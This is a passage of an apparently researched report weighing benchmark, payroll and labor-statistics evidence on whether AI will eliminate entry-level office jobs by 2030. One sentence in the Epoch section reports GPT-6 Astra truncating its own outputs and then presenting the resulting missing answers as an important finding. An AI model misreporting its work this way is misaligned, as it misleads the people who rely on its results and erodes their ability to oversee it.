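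The trend has held up well under scrutiny. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although a systematic error in those times could make any single horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found that AI models have almost as much trouble with tasks that take people 2 minutes as with those that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes progress before 2025 look more impressive than it was, but has little effect on the recent gains, which are all above 30 minutes.

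METR's trend is harder to defend when applied to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates based on the trend with what OpenAI and Google had measured in their own work. The estimated horizon, meaning the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If the gap stayed that size and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real work would lag the benchmark by only about a year and a half. But Naam found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied.

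One possible reason is that models do worse on tasks that depend on judgment than on coding, as they did in METR's own update. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

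### Documents that professionals judge

OpenAI's test, GDPval, covers many more professions. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues introduced it in September 2025, with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The AI has to produce what a client or manager would receive, such as a legal brief, a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Other experts in the occupation then compare the AI's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

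An AI whose work was exactly as good as the professional's would win half the time if the judges never called a tie. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, won or tied in 13.7 percent of comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range*. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first round, won or tied in just under half of them.

Much of the later testing compares models with each other. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives models web access and the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, and its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* rates them the way chess federations rate players. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with 1,890 points. On the usual chess scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of their comparisons. Employers can use these ratings to see how fast AI is improving, but not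 whether the top model is better than a professional.

The newer models also take fewer steps per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra took 24, while Claude Fable 5.1 took 60.

OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, concluded from GDPval that people in these occupations could "offload some of their work" to AI and spend the time on something more valuable. He expects augmentation. The scores fit automation equally well, because they measure the quality of documents, not what employers do with the people who used to write them.

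### Complete freelance projects

AI succeeds far less often when it has to deliver a whole project. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 per project.

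For each project, three people compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and decide by majority whether a client would accept the AI's work. The judges agree 94.4 percent of the time, according to Scale Labs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

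At launch in October 2025, the best system had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or 6 of 240 projects. Import AI (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, or about 39 projects, by July 2026. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and the previous record holder scored 4.17 percent.

Both camps can cite these numbers. A sixfold rise in nine months is very fast, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since July. But clients would still have rejected about five projects in six. The index also includes a lot of design, video and 3D work, which few junior staff in law, finance or consulting do, so AI could score much higher on the work Amodei has in mind than it does overall.

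### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

The research group Epoch AI tested six AI models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks came from five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

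*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22 percent of its runs gave no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

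In November, Hong tested the newest models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the six models she tried met the standard for an Epoch employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general AI capability.

The October report also describes how this could change. Epoch dropped one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A model that improves from meeting 65 percent of a task's requirements to meeting 95 percent may change little at the office, since a person still has to find and fix what is wrong. Once the model reliably meets them all, the employer can hand over the whole task. If many tasks are approaching that point together, the effect on jobs could come suddenly after years of little apparent change.

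### What the tests leave out

Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed two benchmarks, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They concluded that the benchmarks' tasks are too clearly defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a profession. Much of the difficulty of office work is finding out what the task is.

Part of that difficulty is that models lack context. An employee knows which spreadsheet is out of date and which client hates surprises, and learns more of this every month. Models did badly at this kind of learning in July 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that month that they struggled to improve at a complex board game even when they could play it repeatedly.

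AI models have become much better at using a company's software. The automation company Zapier tests them on tasks that span customer records, email, calendars and chat. The models have to find the right data, follow a policy document and ignore misleading entries. When Zapier introduced the test, *AutomationBench*, in spring 2026, the best models scored below 10 percent. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 41.4 percent, according to eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*.

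Coordination has also improved, but only in the best models. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which AI works through a simulated nine-hour day, with changing duties, company rules and little direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent. Simulated colleagues are probably easier to work with than real ones, who may have reasons not to cooperate.

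Responsibility for errors is harder to test. Benchmarks usually count all failures equally, whether the failure is an ugly chart or a missed filing deadline. Suppose AI saves a law firm $50 on every document, but a serious mistake costs $5,000. The firm loses money if more than 1 percent of the documents contain such a mistake, so it could lose money even with an excellent score of 98 percent. Someone also has to answer to the client and the court, and firms cannot pass that duty to the software.

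These tests cover physical work only through drawings or plans. In April 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that robots still struggled in unstructured environments. The main exception was driverless cars, which companies already ran on a large scale with promising early safety records. Building sites and patients' homes are also unstructured, so most physical work there was still beyond AI.

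### From a test score to a lost job

A worker has to check what AI produces and redo what it gets wrong. If a project takes *T* hours by hand, checking takes *c* hours and the AI succeeds with probability *p*, then the human time per project is:

c + (1 − p) × T

The table uses the 25-hour average from the Remote Labor Index and assumes that checking takes one hour and that failed work is useless.

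| AI's success rate | Human hours per project | Change from 25 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (best in October 2025) | 25.4 | 2% more |
| 16.1% (best in July 2026) | 22.0 | 12% less |
| 50% | 13.5 | 46% less |
| 90% | 3.5 | 86% less |

In October 2025, then, doing the work without the AI would have been quicker. By July, using it saved time only if checking its work took less than about four hours (0.161 × 25). Failed work is often useful as a draft, so the AI would save more time than these figures show, though mistakes that a checker misses would reduce the savings.

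The saved hours become lost jobs only in some firms. If ten analysts each spend 40 percent of their time on work that AI can do without supervision, six could do what the ten did before, but a company with one analyst would still need that analyst. The larger team might also keep everyone and take on more work, depending on how much demand for its analysis grows when the price falls.

Most jobs include much work that no computer test covers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considered Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but added that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

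Price is another obstacle. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks are not worth what the best models cost. Employers have to wait until a cheaper model becomes good enough for those tasks.

### Furman's thirty-five economists

Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, when it had a staff of about 35. Furman (2026) argues in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did then.

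In October, Furman had provoked an argument when he told Axios that if he had to choose between 20 of the council's current or future PhDs and today's AI, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems." In the November essay, he called that a badly chosen provocation but strengthened the claim.

Furman's main evidence is his own career. As a junior staffer at the Council of Economic Advisers under President Clinton, he tracked economic data, wrote short memos and drafted reports and speeches. He thinks AI could do 95 percent of that job if senior economists directed it. The rest was travel duty, such as finding the council's chair a new tie after a spill. When Furman later chaired the council himself, he spent most of his time in meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress, which AI can't do.

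Furman says the difference is in the tasks, not in how clever or senior the person is. He thinks most junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office, are safer than some senior economists at his old office, because the junior staff spend their days running meetings and building coalitions. An exposure score based on job titles would probably be the same for junior staff in both offices.

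Furman reports that most of the reaction was negative, including from friends and former colleagues. Some replied that AI could replace the chair more easily than the staff. He disagrees, based on what a chair does all day. Others said that AI makes things up or repackages Wikipedia. He considers that criticism a year or two out of date, and to test it, he built a program that turns a short prompt into an economics paper in two to ten hours.

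The newest models failed Epoch's tests on research work much like the council's, but Epoch allowed no human help. Furman keeps ten people to direct the AI and decide what is worth doing, so the results do not necessarily refute him. Even AI work that is only two thirds right could let a smaller staff produce what a larger one used to. For ten people to produce what 35 did, each must produce 3.5 times as much. By Amdahl's law, that requires AI to do at least 71 percent of the work, well below the 90 percent in Amodei's example.

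A stronger objection is that nobody has tested Furman's figure in practice. It is one expert's judgment about an office he left in January 2017, and it covers only the council's past work. A council with 35 people and AI could do much more, and he considers what it should do in future the more important question. But the president can read only so many memos, so demand for the council's traditional work is probably not very elastic.

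Furman also warns that if offices stop hiring beginners because AI does their work, they will eventually run short of people who know enough to direct it. None of the tests measures this problem. Furman himself learned to do the chair's job partly by doing the junior one.

### When AI could do all work

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

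Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, expects full automation to take longer. In a debate that Patel published later that month, he gave a median date of 2040, meaning he considers it equally likely to come before or after that year. He gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself until it is better than any human expert, would happen before 2029.

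Much depends on whether AI will improve in other fields as it has in mathematics. Companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models did badly on METR's open-ended tasks.

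Patel's forecast could hold even if some fields are hard to check, because AI that speeds up AI research could help solve the problem of training for judgment. A METR study from November suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to the same report. But METR's update later that month found that models could not yet design an evaluation METR's researchers would use, and designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research.

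Neither man's date settles whether Amodei is right. On Erdil's view, half of entry-level office jobs could disappear long before 2040, because that would take far less than full automation. Patel's forecast, which sounds closer to Amodei's, is about what AI will be able to do, and employers will need time to adopt it. If AI doesn't match the best experts in every field until 2030, there will be almost no time for unemployment to reach 10 percent by May of that year. Amodei's deadline therefore depends on employers replacing junior staff with AI that is still somewhat less capable than the best experts.

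## Payroll records and national employment statistics

Payroll records, unlike test scores, can show whether employers have stopped hiring. The most detailed American study of these records has found a growing shortfall of young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but no loss of jobs overall. The national unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, slightly lower than when Amodei made his forecast.

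### The youngest workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* first appeared in August 2025. The latest revision (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. It covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. Dropping firms that joined or left avoids counting a new ADP customer's existing workers as new hires, but it also removes start-ups and companies that closed.

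They measured exposure with the same GPT-4-era ratings that Acemoglu used, then ranked the occupations and divided them into five groups. The groups contain equal numbers of occupations, not workers, and large office occupations tend to rank high. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the most exposed fifth of occupations employed 38.3 percent of the sample and the least exposed fifth employed 6.4 percent, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

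Between that month and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Suppose both started at 100. They ended at 89 and 110, and

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Employment in the exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed jobs.

Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. If an aging population needs more home health aides, the gap widens even when the number of junior programmers stays the same. The measure can also count one person twice. A graduate who takes a care job instead of becoming a programmer lowers employment in the more exposed jobs and raises it in the less exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between the exposure groups, but someone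 choosing a first job would not be counted as switching.

Older workers show no such gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent. This is evidence against a general slump in programming or customer service, which should have hurt experienced staff too.

Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent across all ages, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The first of the study's six findings is therefore that there is no evidence of economy-wide job displacement.

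A large employment gap among young workers can coexist with healthy national totals because the group is small. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI. These exposed young workers therefore made up about 4.2 percent of all workers in the sample, and a shortfall of 21 for every 100 employed in 2022 equals about 0.9 percent of all jobs. If the whole country looked like the sample, that would be about 1.4 million jobs. If AI had caused the entire gap and everyone affected were unemployed, the unemployment rate would be about 0.8 percentage points higher than without AI. The true effect must be smaller, because the sample contains too many exposed occupations and many of these people found other work.

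### Why the estimate went from 13 to 19 percent

The first version of the study reported a 13 percent decline and the latest reports 19 percent, but much of the difference comes from a change of method.

| Data through | Method | Shortfall among 22-to-25-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Regression that removes firm-level shocks | 13% |
| September 2025 | Regression that removes firm-level shocks | 16% |
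| July 2025 | Simple comparison | 15% |
| June 2026 | Simple comparison | 19% |

The regression compares exposed and less exposed workers after removing changes in employment that affected their whole firm. Suppose a software company loses a big customer and cuts every kind of job by a tenth. The simple comparison counts this as a loss of exposed jobs, because a software company has so many of them, but the regression excludes it because the cut was the same for every kind of job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used this method for the 16 percent estimate of November 2025.

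In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen switched to the simple comparison as their main result because it requires no modeling choices. By that measure, the shortfall grew from 15 to 19 percent in eleven months. They had also improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing occupation codes, since about 30 percent of the records lack a job title. The simple comparison changed little after these revisions. The regression estimates still pointed in the same direction, but *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) acknowledges that they became more sensitive to how the regressions were set up.

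That is a weakness. The simple comparison is easy to reproduce, but it does the least to separate the effects of AI from everything else that happened to these firms.

### The case for AI as the cause

The best evidence comes from comparing occupations by how people use AI in them. Anthropic's Economic Index classifies conversations with its model Claude as automation, when the user hands over a task, or augmentation, when the user works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had fallen in the occupations with the most automation, but had grown about as fast in those with the most augmentation as in any other occupations.

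The three researchers also put automation, augmentation and total AI use into a single regression. Occupations one standard deviation higher in automation had about 10 percent less employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Augmentation was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. An explanation based on interest rates or remote work would not predict this combination.

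The pattern also fits what language models are good at. Employment of young people fell in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, which people can learn from a textbook or a written procedure and which makes up most of what new graduates know. Employment of experienced workers grew in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentoring.

Employers adjusted by hiring less. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, while a gap has opened between the two groups' hiring rates. This is the hiring freeze that Axios described as the first stage of displacement. A later stage may already have begun in California. The revision cites a 2026 study by Hyman and co-authors that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs there among college-educated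 workers in exposed jobs.

The gap varies by occupation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures every month, reports large declines in employment among the youngest software developers and customer service workers. Age makes little difference among stock clerks, and employment has grown faster for young home health aides than for older ones.

Young women are more exposed to AI than young men, mainly because they hold different jobs. In the sample, 43.8 percent of women and 32.4 percent of men work in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Within that fifth, employment of women aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 4.5 percent a year since November 2022, compared with 2.5 percent for men the same age. But young women have also done worse than young men in the least exposed jobs, so AI probably explains little of the difference within each exposure group.

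### What happens when education enters the comparison

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap. This table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms that stayed with ADP from 2018. The ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Differences between occupations taken into account | Gap in employment growth, in points | Approximate 95% range |
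|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains only a little. Education explains about half, and the gap that remains after controlling for education is no longer clearly different from zero.

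The meaning of that result depends on why graduates are struggling. If another problem is hurting college-educated workers, such as an oversupply of degrees, then education is a rival explanation and AI's effect is at most half as large as it looks. But AI may hurt graduates because it does the kind of work they trained for. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure. The same divergence appears in jobs that don't require a degree, which favors the AI explanation. Customer service, for example, is an exposed job that many people do without one.

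The timing of the decline also makes it harder to attribute to AI. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, when office workers were more likely than waiters to keep their jobs. By November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs were back to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later decline is more than a return to normal. But with the broadest set of adjustments in a February 2026 update, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab concludes that something other than AI probably caused the earlier part of the decline.

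The sample also has too many large firms and manufacturers, and too few restaurants and shops, to be typical of the country. The gap is wider in ADP's records than in national surveys. Most of that difference comes from education, health care and public administration, and part of it from recent changes to how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

For these reasons the researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. Others who quote the 19 percent figure often omit this caveat.

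### The same question in other records

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the AI explanation comes from Denmark, where government records link workers to their employers. In 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined those records with surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

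*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a 2026 update of an earlier study, found the same pattern by age as in the United States. But employment had changed no differently at firms that encourage the use of AI than at firms that don't, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. If AI were causing the decline, one would expect employment to fall more at firms that encourage its use. People's tasks had changed, but their employment, hours and earnings had not, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

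An American study found contrary evidence. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used résumés and job postings to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Junior employment fell sharply at the adopters, while senior employment hardly changed. The adopters' postings for junior jobs also increasingly left out tasks that AI can do.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI. Many employees use chatbots whether or not their employer encourages it, which would hide an effect in the Danish data. Firms that adopt AI may differ from non-adopters in other ways, such as being in industries that overhired in 2021. Firms that have not adopted AI may also stop hiring juniors because they expect to adopt it soon.

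Lee Tucker (2026) used the US Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which come mainly from the reports employers file for unemployment insurance. These cover nearly all private employers, so they avoid the doubt about whether ADP's customers are representative. But they record a worker's industry, not occupation, so an accountant at a hospital counts as a hospital worker. Tucker compared industries within each state and found that hiring of early-career workers dropped in those exposed to AI immediately after ChatGPT's release. After adjustments, some of the trends may have started before the release.

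A drop that began as soon as ChatGPT was released is suspicious, because in late 2022 few companies had any use for a chatbot and the model behind it was far weaker than today's. SIEPR cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT's release, but after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022.

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale measure how quickly the mix of occupations is changing across the whole workforce, using the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore an earlier mix. In October 2025 they found that the mix had changed only about one percentage point more since ChatGPT's release than it had at the same stage of the internet's spread, and that the shift had begun before ChatGPT. In 2026 they used the government's monthly household survey and found little relationship between exposure to AI and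 total employment. A follow-up study that accounted for other differences between occupations had the same result.

The national statistics don't contradict *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which also finds no effect on total employment. The monthly survey includes too few 22-to-25-year-olds in any one occupation to detect a gap like the one in ADP's payroll records.

Scott Davis (2026), an economist at the Dallas Fed, found that pay was rising in exposed occupations where experience earns a large premium, which fits the idea that AI replaces beginners and helps experienced workers. But average pay also rises when employers hire fewer beginners, who earn the least. In the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, falling wages save many jobs, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had so far adjusted the number of jobs more than base pay, which excludes bonuses and stock.

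Remote work remains a serious alternative explanation. It slows on-the-job learning, so beginners are worth less to firms whose staff work from home. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler (2026) found that exposure to remote work could explain the falling share of juniors among new hires in AI-exposed jobs. Yet when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of that exposure, the gap shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Lambert and Schindler studied the mix of new hires, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied the number of people employed, but that difference probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

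There is strong evidence that employers have cut entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI. AI is unlikely to have caused most of the cut before 2024, but it could plausibly have caused part of the cut since then, when the models had improved and were more widely used.

### McCrory's analysis of unemployment

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, summed up 18 months of the company's research on jobs. Lichtenberg reported that McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market. There were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job was close to its highest in decades.

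In his own analysis, McCrory compared occupations. He used Anthropic's data to identify jobs in which customers use Claude to automate a large share of the tasks, and found that unemployment among workers in those jobs had not risen relative to other jobs. SIEPR gets a similar result with a different measure of exposure. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

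McCrory attributed this to AI's uneven abilities. Every occupation on the Labor Department's list includes at least one task that Claude does not handle. People who know a subject well also get better results from Claude and recover better when it makes mistakes, so expertise is still worth paying for.

These comparisons are good evidence against mass layoffs of office workers. They are much weaker evidence about entry-level jobs, because government surveys classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never worked isn't counted in any occupation. A programmer who loses a job and starts driving a delivery van counts as an employed driver. A hiring freeze could therefore go on for some time without raising unemployment in the occupations exposed to AI.

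Lichtenberg wrote that if employers were replacing junior consultants and lawyers as fast as Amodei described, McCrory's figures should already show some divergence. That is true for people already in those jobs, but unemployment among recent graduates is a better indicator for people who never got one. SIEPR puts that rate at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. McCrory himself noted that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs had softened over the past year.

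McCrory works for Amodei's company but published a result that makes Amodei's forecast look less likely, so the result is harder to dismiss as marketing. He allowed that Amodei could be right later if AI starts to automate innovation itself.

### The US labor market in November 2026

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The same release lowered the totals for September and October by 78,000.

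| Measure | November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.0%, down 0.1 points in a month |
| Change in payroll jobs | −6,000 |
| Average monthly job growth, September to November | 47,000 |
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 61.8% |
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job | 80.7% |
| Hourly pay over 12 months | +3.0% |
| Labor force over 12 months, as published | Down about 1 million |
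| Labor force over 12 months, measured consistently | Up 337,000 |

Rainey quotes two economists who read these numbers in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called them "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the report "shockingly weak" because few industries were hiring. Both descriptions fit an economy with few layoffs and few openings.

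The job losses by industry don't point to AI in particular. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing lost 13,000, and governments cut 12,000. Manufacturers added 13,000, partly because of investment in AI.

The published drop of one million in the labor force comes from the new population estimates that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) adopted in January 2026, which include fewer men aged 25 to 54 and more women over 65. BLS's *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026) reports that the change cut the measured labor force by 1.4 million in one step. The change left the unemployment rate the same.

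A real but smaller decline in participation followed. The rate was half a percentage point lower in August than in January, according to BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026), and both months use the new estimates. By November it had recovered 0.2 points.

Longer job searches are also weaker evidence of a hiring freeze than they appear. The typical unemployed person in November had been searching for 12.2 weeks, the longest in five years, which is what a hiring freeze would produce. But Berger points out that the number of people unemployed for 15 weeks or more has hardly changed over the past year. The number unemployed for less time has fallen, which raises the average.

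### Immigration, aging and interest rates

Job growth can now be this slow without raising unemployment, mainly because so few people are joining the labor force. Arrivals in the United States fell from about 4.7 million in 2024 to about 2.6 million in 2025, according to Gooding's *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans* (2026). AEI's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026) estimates that 340,000 to 890,000 more people will leave the country than enter it in 2026, and at the midpoint of that range the population would shrink.

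Berger thinks the economy now needs only a few tens of thousands of new jobs a month to keep unemployment steady, down from the 125,000 to 150,000 that economists used to assume. An occasional monthly loss is normal at that pace, so November's loss of 6,000 jobs is not evidence that AI is displacing workers.

Lower immigration could also hide some displacement. The labor force grew by more than 1 million the previous year. If it had grown as much again, it would have about 660,000 more people. Even if none of them had found work, unemployment would be about 4.4 percent ((6.9 million + 0.66 million) ÷ (170.5 million + 0.66 million)). Lower immigration can therefore hide an effect the size of Goldman's forecast, but not one close to Amodei's.

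Aging also distorts the totals, but it has little effect on the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. That share shows no general loss of work, though it excludes most of the young workers in the Stanford study because they are under 25.

Higher interest rates affect hiring more directly, because they make it more expensive to borrow to expand. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak report to elevated rates and inflation. Higher rates are a good explanation for the general slowdown in hiring but a poor one for the gap among young workers, which kept widening long after rates peaked and barely changes when researchers adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

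AI could also be slowing hiring across the economy, if firms produce more with the same staff. Andrew Husby of the bank BNP Paribas said productivity growth was making up for more of the slow job growth. He did not attribute this to AI, and the wider evidence is thin. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks twelve possible signs that AI is transforming the economy. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of this, three showed mild evidence and two strong evidence. Total factor productivity was growing no faster than before. One of the two strong signs, the rising share of income that goes to owners of capital, continues a trend that began long before ChatGPT.

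### From the present figures to May 2030

The data already rule out the claims that AI has caused mass unemployment or removed half of entry-level office jobs. Goldman's forecast of a half-point rise in unemployment over ten years is harder to check. That is 0.05 points a year, and the unemployment rate often moves by more in a single month for no particular reason.

The gap among young workers is closer to what Amodei predicted. It widened by four points from July 2025 to June 2026, and at that pace it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030. To reach 50 percent by then, it would have to widen almost twice as fast after June 2026. This calculation is generous to Amodei in attributing the whole gap to AI and counting growth in other jobs as a loss of exposed ones. It could also be unfair to him, because it assumes a steady pace and he expects AI's effects to accelerate.

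Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they don't know whether the patterns in their payroll records will accelerate, stabilize or reverse. The records stop in June 2026, three months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model in METR's tests to finish tasks that take a person about a week. Employers also need time to change their plans after a new model's release. The records therefore mostly show the effects of AI that could do tasks that take a person a few hours at most.

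Today's low unemployment rate is also weak evidence about 2030. To reach 10 percent by May of that year, unemployment would have to rise by about 1.7 percentage points a year, starting now. It rose slightly faster than that between the end of 2006 and the end of 2009, but that was during a financial crisis, whereas Amodei expects a boom. The rate has fallen by about a quarter of a point in the past six months.

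## What employers report about adoption, hiring and layoffs

Payroll records show that employers have hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, but they don't show why. Employers can explain their decisions, though they aren't always honest about them. In mid-2026, about four in five American firms told the government they did not use AI, and few said it had changed how many people they employed.

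### How many firms use AI, and how much

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. From December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17 and 20 percent said yes, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed reported a figure of just over 21 percent for the second quarter. The Federal Reserve (2026) pointed out that earlier figures are not comparable, because until November 2025 the survey asked only about using AI to produce goods or services.

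The headline figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18 percent of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 employed 32 percent of workers. The average firm that used AI therefore had about twice as many workers as the average firm that did not.

Even that understates how many people use AI at work. In November 2025 about 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for their jobs, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. If every worker at the adopting firms used it, they would make up only 32 percent, so many of the others probably use it at firms that report no AI use. (The comparison is rough, because the survey of individuals also covers government employees.)

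The Census figure also doesn't measure how much a firm uses AI. A company counts as a user whether one employee consulted a chatbot once or a thousand engineers run AI agents all day. Spending per employee is a better measure of intensity. If two firms in ten use AI and both triple their spending on it, the adoption rate stays at 20 percent. Executives at AI companies see the spread of AI mainly through sales, which grow when existing customers buy more, so adoption can look much faster to them than to an economist reading the Census survey.

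Intensive use of AI is still unusual. SIEPR reports that most adopters use AI in only one or two business functions, or more widely but infrequently. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, finds that over half of its clients pay for AI, but technology firms are overrepresented among them. In Ramp's data, employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after firms adopted AI, mainly at the firms that spent the most on it per employee. This growth is hard to reconcile with AI rapidly displacing workers, though growing firms also have more money to spend on AI.

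Other employers report little effect on staffing. In the Census data, 5 percent of firms reported any effect on employment, and as many reported gains as losses. Four in five executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed said AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity.

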